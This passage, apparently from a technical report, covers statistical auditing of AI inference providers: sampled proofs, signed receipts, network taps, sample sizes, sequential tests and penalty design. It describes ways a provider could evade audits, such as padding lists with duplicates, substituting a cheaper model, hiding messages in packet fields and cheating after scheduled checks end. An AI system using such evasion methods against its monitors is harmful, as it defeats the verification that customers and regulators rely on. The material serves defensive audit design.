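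A provider could also add duplicate reports to the list. Adding nine copies of every true report would cut the false-report rate from 1% to about 0.1%, and the auditor would probably miss the duplication, because a sample of 300 is unlikely to contain two copies of the same report. Each report therefore needs a unique number from the customer's request, and the auditor should compare the length of the list with billing records.

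The provider also has until midnight to replace a false report with a true one. It could serve customers from a cheap model during busy hours, rerun their requests on the registered model at night, and record the new answers. Every report on the list would then be true, but the recorded answers would not be the ones that customers received.

Signed receipts deal with all these problems for customers who use them. With each reply, the provider sends a signed hash of the request and the answer. After the provider lodges the root, the customer's software requests the hashes that connect the receipt to the root. If the provider can't supply them, the customer has signed evidence of an omission.

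The auditor can also buy answers anonymously and check their receipts. If the provider can't tell the auditor's requests from others and 300 receipts all match, the auditor can conclude that at most about 1% of reports are missing or altered, by the same reasoning as for proofs. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes such an audit for language models. The provider returns each answer with a commitment that covers the scores from which it chose the tokens, and the auditor reveals its identity only after receiving the answers.

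Receipts cover only requests from outside customers. A regulator or a foreign government may also want to know about work that the provider does for itself, which no customer can report. Cankaya's system therefore records traffic with *network taps*, devices outside the provider's control that sit on the cables connecting groups of AI chips to the outside. The taps hash everything that passes, without interpreting it, and only the hashes reach the verifier. The provider gets a copy of what each tap sends, so it can recompute the hashes and confirm that the tap sends nothing else.

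The provider stores the traffic itself and writes a guide to it, which lists, for example, the time range of the hashes that cover the answer to a given request. Nobody has to trust this guide, because the verifier can pick hashes at random and have the data behind them checked against it. For that check, Cankaya prefers a rerun in a sealed facility, with zero-knowledge proofs as a later alternative.

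*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) specifies such a device in more detail. The device also rewrites the unused fields and the timing of network packets, where a provider could hide messages. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months. The device makes it hard to get the results of secret computation out unnoticed, though it does not directly prevent the computation itself. This works only if the results have no other way out, so somebody has to guard the building and check the cabling. The paper leaves open how much of the outgoing traffic a provider could realistically account for, since much of it has nothing to do with inference.

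The work on international agreements treats completeness as a separate task. Baker and colleagues require that a party's declarations be both correct and complete, and they divide this into four checks:

- The declared computations took place as declared.
- They complied with the rules.
- The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
- The party has no hidden data centres.

Sampled proofs contribute to the first of these. Baker and colleagues argue that the whole arrangement is about as strong as its weakest check, because a party that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught.

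For the third check, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe *compute accounting* in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. A data centre records what its chips did, others verify the entries, and the data centre then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. Suppose a provider's 1,000 chips provide 24,000 chip-hours a day, and its million recorded requests for the day account for 20,000. The remaining 4,000 would be enough for another 200,000 requests of the same size, so the provider would have to explain what else the chips were doing.

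Power meters can provide a rough independent check. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests whether a site's power draw can show that it is training a model when its operator has declared only inference. Training produces a regular rhythm in the power signal that is absent from the paper's model of inference, although the operator may be able to filter some of it out. While a meter might reveal a secret training run, it would not show that 200,000 customer requests were missing from a list.

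The measures a provider needs depend on who relies on the audit. Receipts and anonymous purchases should be enough for customers who want to know they are getting the model they pay for, and the provider could introduce both without new hardware. Taps and guarded buildings make sense mainly when auditors need to know what all of the chips were doing.

### Live traffic and test sets

If an auditor ignored the day's list and instead sent the provider prepared questions, demanding proofs for the answers, those proofs would cover only those questions, even if they were all valid. The provider could also switch models for the audit, the risk that *Trust from afar* raised. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) counters this by binding the provider with a commitment before the auditor's query.

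The problem extends beyond switching models. Luck and colleagues found that most cryptographic schemes for certifying models guarantee a model's behaviour only on a fixed audit dataset, which is why their certified model could fail on fresh data. They propose stricter security definitions and a general protocol that meets them.

A random sample from the day's list avoids this difficulty because the auditor draws it from the same requests that the conclusion is about. The sample supports no claim about other requests, including the next day's.

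Some systems try to make test questions indistinguishable from live traffic. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of independent computers in which inference and verification jobs arrive in the same format, so that a computer can't behave well only when it is verifying. An auditor that writes its own questions would also have to imitate the accounts, timing and subjects of real customers. Sampling from the list avoids this problem, because the provider has already answered every request by the time the challenge appears. Anonymous purchases must still look like ordinary customer requests, because a provider that recognised the auditor's accounts could issue correct receipts to those accounts and leave other customers' requests off the list.

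## Choosing the number of checks in one audit window

Once the provider has committed to its list and can't influence the draw, the auditor can calculate its risk of missing every false report. The auditor chooses the false-report rate it wants to rule out and the risk it will accept of missing every false report at that rate. These two choices determine the number of checks.

### The probability of missing every false report

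Take a window of ten reports, two of them false, from which the auditor draws three. The first report drawn is true with probability 8/10. If it is, seven of the remaining nine are true, so the second is true with probability 7/9, and the third with probability 6/8. The auditor therefore misses both false reports with probability

8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 = 0.467.

Counting possible samples gives the same answer. There are 120 ways to choose three reports from ten, and 56 ways to choose three from the eight true ones, and 56/120 is 0.467. For N reports, D of them false, and n checks, the probability is

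P(miss) = C(N − D, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Statisticians call this a *hypergeometric* probability.

A simpler formula comes from the product. Its first factor is (N − D)/N, which equals 1 − p, where p is the false-report rate. The later factors are all smaller, because each true report that the auditor removes from the pool raises the share of false ones among the rest. Therefore

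P(miss) ≤ (1 − p)^n.

In the ten-report example, the simple formula gives 0.8³, or 0.512, which is clearly above the exact probability. For a million reports with 10,000 false ones and 299 checks, the formula gives 4.954% and the exact probability is 4.951%.

The auditor wants this probability to be at most α, for example 0.05. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n ≤ α and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

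n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p).

For α = 0.05 and p = 0.01 the result is 298.07, so the auditor needs 299 checks. (The 300 checks in the earlier examples are a round number close to this.)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3. So after n clean checks, the 95% bound on the false-report rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. A thousand clean checks give a bound of about 0.3%. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

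The table gives the number of checks for several bounds, assuming that every check passes.

| False-report rate to rule out | False reports in a million | Checks at 95% confidence | Checks at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra checks than tightening the bound. Going from 95% to 99% confidence takes about half as many checks again, and at a bound of 1%, going from 99% to 99.9% takes only another 229. Lowering the bound from 1% to 0.1% takes ten times as many checks. An auditor with 2,995 clean checks would do better to state the 0.1% bound, because the chance of missing a rate of 1% is already about one in 12 trillion.

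### Why the size of the window hardly matters

The formula for n depends on the rate p but not on the number of reports N. If 1% of the reports are false, the first draw has a 1% chance of hitting one, whatever N is. N matters only because each true report drawn leaves the false ones slightly more common among the rest. In a window of a million reports, 299 draws remove 0.03% of them, so this effect is negligible. In a window of 1,000, they would remove almost a third.

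The next table gives the exact number of checks needed to rule out a rate of 1% at 95% confidence.

| Reports in the window | False reports at 1% | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 258 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 294 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 298 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 299 |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 299 |

Wendelberger's *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, shows the same levelling off for inventories of nuclear material containers. To rule out defect rates of 10%, 5% and 3% at 95% confidence, staff must remeasure 29, 59 and 99 containers, respectively. These numbers stay the same for inventories from 15,000 to 10,000,000 containers.

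In small windows the auditor should use the exact formula, which saves checks. The formula assumes a whole number of defects, but 3% of a 78-item inventory is 2.34 items. Wendelberger treats this as a mixture of inventories with two and three defects and gets 58 checks. Putting 2.34 straight into a generalised version of the formula gives 56, which is too few. The auditor can avoid the problem by stating the bound as a whole number of reports. For 78 reports at 95% confidence, 61 checks rule out two or more false ones and 49 rule out three or more. IPPC's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008), an international standard for inspecting plant shipments, also uses the exact (hypergeometric) formula for small lots, with simpler approximations for large ones.

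Large and small windows need nearly the same number of checks, so splitting a day into smaller windows multiplies the total. For a day with a million requests, a separate 1% bound for each hour would take about 297 checks per hour, or roughly 7,100 in all.

Without such a split, the bound applies only to the day as a whole. Suppose one customer sent 10,000 of the million requests and 9,900 of that customer's answers were false. The day's false-report rate would still be below 1%. To give the customer a 1% bound on its own requests, the auditor has to draw 294 checks from those 10,000 reports. Los Alamos similarly samples each category of nuclear material separately, with a stricter limit for the most sensitive one.

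### Rare false reports

If an auditor samples 299 of a million reports and finds none false, almost 10,000 of the million could still be false. With 9,967 false reports, the chance of finding none in the sample is just over 5%, so the auditor can't rule that number out at 95% confidence. The chance is about 50% with about 2,300 false reports and 74% with 1,000.

In the extreme case, only one of the million reports is false, but it matters a great deal, perhaps because a doctor relied on the answer. A random sample of n of the N reports includes it with probability n/N, which is 0.03% for 299 checks. The auditor would have to check 950,000 reports to catch it with 95% probability. Catching at least one of ten false reports with the same probability takes about 259,000 checks, and catching at least one of 100 takes about 29,500.

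Liu and Tsai considered random checks of this kind for compressed model files, where the auditor would recompute k of a file's N blocks. If somebody has altered m blocks, the probability of detection is at most km/N, so k must grow in proportion to N/m. They conclude that sampling is weakest where detection matters most, and recommend recomputing the whole file whenever possible. For inference, that would mean proving every report, which sampling is meant to avoid.

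Many proof systems can expose one wrong value among billions with a few random checks, because they encode the calculation with so much redundancy that a single wrong value changes a large part of the encoding. Lim and Yong note that the list of intermediate results in their system has no such encoding. A list of reports has none either. One false report among a million leaves the other 999,999 unchanged, so a small sample will probably miss it.

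The auditor doesn't need to sample when somebody already suspects a particular report. The provider has committed to the whole list, so the auditor can name that report and demand its proof. Audit rules could let customers nominate answers for proof. The auditor would have to exclude nominated reports from the statistics, because the formulas hold only for reports drawn at random.

### How nuclear inspectors and financial auditors choose

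The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to verify that nobody has diverted material to weapons. In its glossary of safeguards terms, IAEA (2022) gives the basic formula for the number of items to verify:

n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up.

Here N is the number of items, D the number of defective ones, and β the accepted probability of missing them all, which corresponds to α above. The inspectors miss every defective item if all D are among the N − n items they did not check. The probability of this is at most (1 − n/N)^D, and the formula comes from setting this bound equal to β. With 1,000 items, ten of them defective, and β = 0.05, the formula gives 259, one more than the exact answer. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* reports that the exact number is at most three smaller than the formula's result in all cases relevant to safeguards.

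The inspectors calculate D from the amount of material that would matter if it were missing. If that amount is 20 kg and each container holds 2 kg, a diverter has to empty at least ten containers, so D is 10. An inference auditor could likewise start by asking how many false reports a day would do serious harm. If the answer is 1,000, the auditor needs about 2,990 checks in a day of a million requests and about 29,900 in a day of ten million. The number of checks grows roughly in proportion to the number of requests in the window, because the same number of false reports is a smaller share of a longer list.

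The IAEA's common low, medium and high detection probabilities are 20%, 50% and 90%, all below 95%. For a false-report rate of 1% in a large window, reaching them would require 23, 69 and 230 checks, respectively.

The US Department of Energy (DOE 2011) lets a nuclear site check a sample instead of taking a full inventory. For every category of material, the sample must be able to rule out a given defect rate at 95% confidence. That rate is 3% for the most sensitive category, 5% for the next, and 10% for the rest. The Los Alamos tables implement this rule.

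Financial auditors do the reverse. GAO's *FAM Volume 1* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office's manual for auditing federal agencies, generally sets the tolerable rate of rule-breaking transactions at 5%. If an agency's internal controls work well, the auditor may use 80% confidence and check 32 transactions. If they don't, the manual specifies 95% confidence and 58 transactions. The formula gives 58.4 for the second case, which should be rounded up to 59, because 58 checks leave a 5.1% chance of missing a 5% rate.

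Plant inspectors commonly use a 99% confidence level for plants intended for planting, and between 80% and 95% for fruit, vegetables and cut flowers, according to the North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO).

A tolerance of 5% would be loose for an inference audit, since it allows up to 50,000 false reports a day in the running example. A 1% tolerance seems a better starting point for customers who want to know they are getting the model they pay for. If requests are of similar size, a provider that falsified 1% of its reports could save at most about 1% of its computing. An auditor worried about rarer, more harmful false reports needs a lower tolerance and has to weigh it against the extra proofs required.

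### Adding the risk of an accepted false proof

So far the calculation has assumed that a false report always fails its check. The IAEA allows for measurement error by distinguishing *selection probability*, the chance that the sample contains a defective item, from *identification probability*, the chance that the measurement then shows that the item is defective. A defect is detected only if both happen. An instrument can easily miss a defect when only a little material has been taken from a container, so inspectors may have to divide their sample among several measurement methods.

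For a proof, the identification probability is 1 minus the soundness error, ε. Over n proofs, the chance that the verifier accepts at least one false statement is at most nε, because the probability that any of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. This is true even if the errors are related. If the false-report rate is p or more, the auditor sees a clean sample with probability at most

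(1 − p)^n + nε.

With 299 checks and a soundness error of 2^−100, the first term is 0.0495 and the second is about 2 × 10^−28. Even if the provider could try to forge each proof 2^60 times (about a billion billion), the second term would be about 3 in 10 billion. The soundness error would have to be about 1 in 60,000 per proof to add half a percentage point to the auditor's risk.

Measurement errors can also lead to a report of missing material when none is missing. The IAEA calls the chance of this the *false alarm probability* and generally sets it at a small value such as 1%. A provider that serves the registered integer model should have no false alarms if its software works and it has kept the records. The formulas in this section assume such a provider and would be of little use for one that serves in floating point.

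### When a check fails

Suppose that 298 of the 299 proofs are valid and one check fails. The auditor can still calculate an upper bound on the false-report rate, by finding the rate at which one failure or none would occur with a probability of exactly 5%. With k failures in n checks, it solves

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(n−i) = α, summing over i from 0 to k.

Statisticians call the result the *Clopper–Pearson* bound. With no failures it reduces to the earlier formula. For one failure in 299 the equation is

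(1 − p)^299 + 299p(1 − p)^298 = 0.05,

and its solution is p = 0.0158. The bound rises from 1% to about 1.6%, or some 15,800 reports in a million. The table shows the effect of more failures, and how many checks would have been needed to keep the bound at 1%.

| Failed checks | 95% bound from 299 checks | Checks for a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 628 |
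| 3 | 2.6% | 773 |

If the registered model gives a different output from the recorded one in even a single check, the day's list contains a false report. That finding matters more than the upper bound. The false report is also unlikely to be the only one. If only one of the million reports were false, the sample would include it in about one in 3,300 audits. Even with 171 false reports, fewer than 5% of samples would include any, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that at least 172 of the day's reports were false.

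A missing proof counts as a failure in the upper bound, but it doesn't show that the report was false. Similarly, GAO requires auditors to treat a transaction as a deviation if they can't examine it or verify it another way, and to consider whether the reason suggests fraud.

GAO also says auditors should test the entire sample even after finding a violation, and should investigate the nature and cause of each violation. These rules would suit an inference audit, where the remaining checks help show whether a failure was a rare fault or part of a widespread practice.

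GAO also warns auditors against enlarging a sample after a bad result and then evaluating it with the ordinary tables. Suppose an auditor finds one failure in 299 checks and checks another 174 reports, hoping to state the 1% bound on the basis of one failure in 473. If the true failure rate is 1%, the first sample has no failures 5.0% of the time. Another 2.6% of the time, it has one failure and the extra reports have none. The auditor would therefore wrongly state the 1% bound 7.6% of the time, despite claiming a risk of at most 5%.

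An auditor who wants to allow one failure should therefore choose 473 checks before the draw. This may be fairer to an honest provider with an occasional fault. If a bug makes 0.1% of the provider's reports false, a sample of 299 will contain at least one failure on about 26% of days. With 473 checks and one permitted failure, the provider would fail the audit on only about 8% of days, and the auditor could still state the same 1% bound when the provider passed. Allowing no failures takes fewer proofs and gives the provider a stronger reason to fix its bugs.

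### What 95% confidence means

The day's list is fixed before the draw, so its false-report rate is also fixed, though the auditor doesn't know it. Only the sample is random. The 95% is therefore a probability about the sample, assuming a rate of 1% or more, and not the probability that the rate is that high.

Nuclear inspectors describe the strength of their checks in the same conditional way. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) defines detection probability assuming that someone has diverted one *significant quantity* of material, roughly enough for a bomb. A detection probability of 90% therefore does not indicate how likely a diversion is.

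A 95% confidence level also does not mean that 95% of the auditor's conclusions are correct. If a provider's false-report rate is exactly 1% every day, at least one check fails on about 19 days out of 20, and the auditor does not conclude that the rate is below 1%. On the remaining day, every check passes and the auditor does draw that conclusion. It is wrong every time, even though the method has its claimed 95% confidence.

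To get a probability that the rate is below 1%, the auditor has to add its beliefs from before the audit. Statisticians call these beliefs a *prior*, and the approach *Bayesian*. The simplest is the uniform prior, under which every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After n clean checks, the probability that the rate is above p is then

(1 − p)^(n+1).

For 299 checks and p = 0.01, this is 0.049, so the probability that the rate is below 1% is 95.1%. The two approaches give almost the same number here, which may be why people often confuse them.

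But the uniform prior is a strange description of an auditor's beliefs. It implies that, before seeing any evidence, the auditor was 99% sure that more than 1% of the reports were false and expected about half of them to be false.

A different prior can change the answer a lot. Suppose the auditor thinks the provider is either entirely honest or falsifies exactly 1% of its reports. If the auditor gave cheating a 10% probability before the audit, 299 clean checks lower that probability to about 0.5%. If the starting probability was 90%, they lower it only to about 31%. If the suspected falsification rate is instead 0.1% and the starting probability is 50%, the same 299 clean checks lower it only to 43%.

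A regulator and a loyal customer could reasonably reach different conclusions from the same audit. The auditor should therefore publish the numbers of reports, checks and failures along with the bound, so that readers can combine them with their own view of the provider.

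## Auditing over many windows and against a provider who plans ahead

An auditor that can run only ten checks a day learns little about any one day. If all ten are clean, the 95% upper bound on that day's false-report rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. After thirty such days the auditor has 300 clean checks, which bound the rate for the whole month at about 1%. A provider that knows the schedule can exploit the difference between these two bounds.

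### A month or thirty days

If the provider falsifies a steady 1% of its reports, ten checks a day have a 9.6% chance of detecting it each day. Lim and Yong give the cumulative chance of detection over k independent audits as 1 − (1 − d)^k, where d is the chance of detection in each audit. Over thirty days, the cumulative chance is 95%. The audits must be enforced so that the provider can't retry or refuse them.

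The monthly bound also holds when the false-report rate changes from day to day. Suppose the daily rates are p₁ to p₃₀, with equal traffic every day and an average of p. The chance that all 300 checks pass is at most

(1 − p₁)^10 × … × (1 − p₃₀)^10 ≤ (1 − p)^300,

because thirty numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are all equal. Setting (1 − p)^300 to 0.05 gives p = 0.99%.

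This argument fails when traffic is unequal. Suppose one day has ten million requests, the other 29 have a million each, and every day gets ten checks. A provider could falsify 390,000 reports on the busy day, which is 1% of the month's total but only 3.9% of that day's. The ten checks would have a 67% chance of missing them all. The auditor can prevent this by allocating checks in proportion to traffic.

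Even if every day has the same traffic, a provider can put all its false reports into one day. If it falsifies 200,000 of that day's million reports, the month's rate is only 0.67%, so a monthly bound of 1% would still be true. But 20% of that day's reports would be false, and ten checks that day would find none of them about 11% of the time.

The auditor should therefore match the window to the period over which false reports would do harm. A customer that fears paying full price for a cheaper model cares about the monthly bill, so ten checks a day may be enough. A regulator worried that 10,000 false reports in a single day could do serious damage needs 299 checks every day, or 8,970 a month. Those checks also bound the monthly rate of false reports at about 0.03%, so a strict daily audit is also a strict monthly audit, though the reverse does not hold.

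Detection depends mainly on the sampling fraction, the share of all reports that the auditor checks. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of D false reports, the auditor needs a sampling fraction of about 3/D, whether the provider spreads the false reports over the month or bunches them together. Bunching slightly helps the auditor. With ten checks a day, the probability that all 300,000 false reports escape detection is 4.9% if the provider spreads them evenly and 2.8% if they all fall on one day.

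If all thirty daily samples are clean, the auditor can also state with 95% confidence that no day had a false-report rate of 26% or more. It doesn't need to correct for making thirty comparisons, because on any such day there was at least a 95% chance that a false report would appear in that day's sample. *RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021) uses the same reasoning for elections in which one audit must confirm several results. The reasoning doesn't apply to an auditor that publishes a separate conclusion for each clean day, whatever happens on the others. If 26% of reports were false every day, that auditor would publish one or two wrong conclusions a month.

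### Looking at the results early

When proofs arrive one at a time, the auditor may be tempted to stop as soon as the results look good enough. This is harmless if passing requires 299 clean checks, because a single failure rules out a pass. But if the auditor tolerates some failures, stopping this way weakens the statistical guarantee.

In the earlier example, extending the sample from 299 checks to 473 after one failure raised the auditor's risk of a wrong pass from 5% to 7.6%. If the auditor is also willing to extend it to 628 checks and allow two failures, the risk rises to 9.3%. If the auditor is then willing to extend it to 773 checks and allow three, the risk rises to 10.7%.

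*Bayes with No Shame* (2026) measured the same effect by simulating 200 tosses of a fair coin and testing for bias at five points in each run, with a nominal error rate of 5% per test. The tests wrongly found a bias in 16.5% of runs. According to *Always Valid Inference* (2015), stopping at the first apparently significant result can push the error rate to 100% if there is no limit on the number of observations.

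A *sequential test* repairs this by keeping a running score that has the same meaning however often the auditor looks. To test whether the false-report rate is 1% or more, the auditor can start with a score of T = 1 and update it after each check:

- After a valid proof, multiply T by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009.
- After a failure, multiply T by 0.1.
- If T reaches 20, stop and state the 1% bound.

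The multipliers compare two hypotheses, rates of 0.1% and 1%. A valid proof is slightly more likely at 0.1% than at 1%, and a failure is a tenth as likely.

If the true rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is

0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1.

The score then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. By *Ville's inequality*, a gambler who starts with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long the game lasts. If the true rate is above 1%, the game is unfavorable and the chance is smaller. The auditor can therefore look at the score after every check and stop at any time, with a total chance of error of at most 5%. The 0.1% is a guess at a good provider's rate, and a poor guess makes the audit longer but doesn't raise the 5% limit.

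The table compares this test with plans that fix the number of checks and permitted failures in advance.

| Failed checks | Checks in a fixed plan | Checks in the sequential test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 332 |
| 1 | 473 | 587 |
| 2 | 628 | 842 |
| 3 | 773 | 1,098 |

The sequential test needs more checks in each row, but the auditor doesn't have to guess the number of failures beforehand. With a guess of 0% instead of 0.1%, a failure would reduce the score to zero and a clean audit would end after 299 checks. The ordinary zero-failure rule is thus a special case of the sequential test. (In small windows each draw noticeably changes the mix of the remaining reports, so Waudby-Smith and colleagues recalculate the multipliers as they go.)

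An auditor can run such a test for every possible rate at once. The rates not yet rejected form an interval, which changes as checks come in. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% probability of containing the true rate at one sample size chosen beforehand. A 95% *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% probability that all of them contain the true rate. An auditor could publish such a bound for the month and update it daily. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated survey data with no real effects and tested them after every ten respondents, from 100 up to 2,500. The error rate stayed below 5% for tests built for such monitoring but rose far above 5% for conventional tests.

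### The precedent from elections

Election officials already use sequential tests in *risk-limiting audits*, which compare machine-counted results with paper ballots. *A gentle introduction to risk-limiting audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) describes how auditors draw ballots at random until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand. The *risk limit* is the largest chance that the audit stops short of a full count when the reported outcome is wrong. Lindeman and Stark warn that people sometimes mistake it for the chance that the final outcome is wrong.

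In a *ballot-polling audit*, auditors look only at the votes on the sampled ballots. Suppose the reported winner has 60% of the valid votes. Lindeman and Stark subtract a small allowance of one percentage point and compare a share of 59% with a tie. The auditors keep a score that starts at 1, multiplying it by 1.18 for each vote for the winner and by 0.82 for each vote for anyone else. If the score rises above 9.9, they confirm the result, with a risk limit of 10%. If it falls below 0.011, they count all the ballots. Fourteen votes in a row for the winner would be enough to confirm the result, but the auditors should expect to examine 120 ballots if the winner really has 60%, and 3,860 if the winner has 52%. *Auditing Indian Elections* (2019) traces BRAVO, the best-known audit of this type, to a sequential test that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945.

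A *comparison audit* is closer to an audit of model inference. The auditors compare each sampled ballot with the machine's record of it, much as a proof compares a report with the registered computation. In an example from Lindeman and Stark, 10,000 people vote, the winner gets 4,000 votes and the runner-up gets 3,500. With a risk limit of 10%, the audit can stop if the first 96 sampled ballots show no errors.

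The single-window formula gives nearly the same number. An error that turns a vote for the runner-up into one for the winner changes the margin by two, so a false winner requires at least 250 such errors, or 2.5% of ballots. The tolerance is set at this rate because the harm to be excluded is a wrong winner. Ruling out an error rate of 2.5% at 90% confidence takes 91 clean checks. The election rule needs a few more because it stays valid if auditors find errors and continue sampling. Each error that inflated the margin by one vote adds 28 ballots to the sample, and each error that inflated it by two adds 140.

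Election auditors often fetch ballots in batches sorted by location. Lindeman and Stark say that auditors must then check the whole batch before deciding whether to stop, because stopping partway would give too much weight to the locations that come first. In an inference audit, a provider could exploit the same weakness by proving its true reports first and hoping that the auditor stops before reaching a false one. The auditor should therefore score checks in the order it drew them, or wait for the full batch.

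The schedule of batches can matter too. *PROVIDENCE* (2022) notes that MINERVA, an audit designed for large first batches, provably keeps its risk limit when auditors fix the schedule before drawing any ballots. PROVIDENCE is more flexible, and Rhode Island's election board has used it.

Since an inference auditor can't fall back on a full count, it can set a maximum number of checks and state no 1% bound if the score has not reached 20 by then. Stopping there never increases the chance of a wrong pass.

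### Reports with unequal stakes

Some false reports matter much more than others. Suppose 1,000 of a day's million reports concern medical treatment, and the only false reports that day are ten of these. A uniform sample of 299 reports includes at least one of the ten only 0.3% of the time.

*Stratified sampling* divides the list into groups and samples each one separately. If the auditor draws 258 of its 299 checks from the medical reports, it catches at least one of the ten with 95% probability. The remaining 41 checks give a looser bound of about 7% on everything else. To keep a 1% bound on the rest, the auditor needs 557 checks in all.

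It can also give each report a weight and draw reports with probability proportional to that weight. The chance that a draw hits a false report is then the false reports' share of the total weight. If every draw is clean, the same formula as before bounds the share of the stakes affected by false reports. Suppose a medical report has a weight of 1,000 and any other report a weight of 1. The ten false reports then carry 0.5% of the total weight, and 299 draws have about a 78% chance of catching at least one. About 600 draws raise this to 95%.

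Financial auditors have long sampled transactions in proportion to their value. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) combines this with confidence sequences to estimate what fraction of a company's reported money is misstated. In the paper's simulations, the large transactions were typically 10 to 1,000 times the size of the small ones. Weighted sampling gave narrower intervals than uniform sampling in every case, and the improvement was greatest when a few transactions made up most of the value.

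Shekhar and colleagues also use an AI system's predictions of which transactions are wrong. Good predictions reduce the number of checks the audit needs. The method adjusts to ignore useless ones, and the statistical guarantee holds regardless of their quality. An inference auditor might build a similar suspicion score from response times, since a smaller model usually answers faster.

The auditor has to fix the groups or weights before the draw. It shouldn't let the provider alone assign them, because the provider could label a medical report as trivial to keep it out of the sample. Customers could mark their own high-stakes requests instead.

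### When cheating doesn't pay

A provider may be honest because cheating would cost it money, even if the auditor would probably miss the false reports. Let g be the provider's gain from each false report, f the sampling fraction, and F the penalty for each false report that the auditor finds. With D false reports, the provider gains gD and expects to pay fDF. D cancels, so cheating doesn't pay if

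g < fF.

With 299 checks in a million reports and a saving of $0.01 per false report, F must exceed 0.01/0.000299, or about $33. This condition applies even to a single false report, which the audit would almost certainly miss. A penalty can therefore deter rare false reports that the audit is unlikely to catch, provided each one is worth little to the provider.

A single fixed penalty for failing the audit has to exceed what the provider could save by falsifying every report. A provider that falsifies 10,000 reports saves $100 and gets caught 95% of the time, so a penalty of about $105 would deter it. But falsifying all million reports would save $10,000, and the provider would still pay the penalty only once, so the penalty would have to exceed $10,000.

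Both calculations assume that the auditor carries out the checks. In the simplest *inspection game*, an inspector decides whether to inspect while the other party decides whether to break the rules. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains that in the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random, so some violations always occur. If the provider were always honest, the auditor would stop checking to save money, and the provider would then gain by cheating.

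An auditor can avoid this by committing to its checks. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods to cover, and another party who can count the inspections and choose when to cheat. If the inspector publicly commits to the right random schedule, the other party obeys the rules as long as inspections remain, but can cheat freely after the last one.

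An inference auditor should never let the provider learn that the month's checks are over. Suppose the auditor runs 299 checks on one random day each month. A provider that falsifies 30% of one day's reports has about a 1 in 30 chance of being audited on that day. Ten checks every day would have a 97% chance of catching it, for roughly the same number of proofs.

### Proof of Sampling

*Proof of Sampling* (Zhang and Wang, 2024) turns the deterrence argument into a protocol for networks in which many independent computers answer requests. The network picks one computer at random to run the model and, with probability p, picks a second to repeat the work. If the answers match, both get paid. If they differ, the network determines who was wrong and penalizes that party.

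Let C be the cost of running the model, R the payment for an answer, S the penalty, and r the share of the network that a cheat controls. Zhang and Wang prove that honesty by everyone is the only equilibrium if

p > C / ((1 − r)(R + S)).

In the paper's example, the payment is 1.2 times the computing cost, the penalty is 150 times that cost, and a cheater controls 10% of the network. Repeating 0.735% of requests is enough to deter cheating in this case. Without collusion (r = 0), the condition becomes C < p(R + S), which is the earlier rule with the lost payment added to the penalty.

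The result depends on several assumptions:

- Everyone in the network knows the model and the input, so secret weights are ruled out.
- A dishonest answer never matches another computer's answer unless the two are colluding.
- Each computer would rather earn the payment than suffer the penalty.
- A successful cheat gains no more than its normal payment without the cost of the work.

The second assumption looks fragile, because two lazy operators could independently choose the same cheaper model and produce identical answers. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this problem and let operators keep their weights secret, since no other computer has to repeat the work.

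The fourth assumption matters just as much with proofs. If somebody offers the operator a bribe of 150 times the computing cost for one particular false answer, the required checking rate without collusion between computers rises from about 0.7% to 50%.

### Deposits that shrink

Some networks take penalties from a deposit. *EigenAI* (2026) describes one in which a committee reruns a disputed answer and can take part of the operator's deposit if the results differ. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, found a flaw in the usual analysis of such systems. If each penalty takes 20% of a $10,000 deposit, the first costs the operator $2,000, the second $1,600 and the third $1,280. The saving from using a cheaper model stays the same, so cheating becomes more attractive after every detection.

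Shang and colleagues calculate that in three existing designs, a dishonest operator could earn 1.5% to 8.2% more than an honest one, even though all three designs pass the usual test for a single request. These figures come from a model with estimated costs, and nobody has observed operators doing this.

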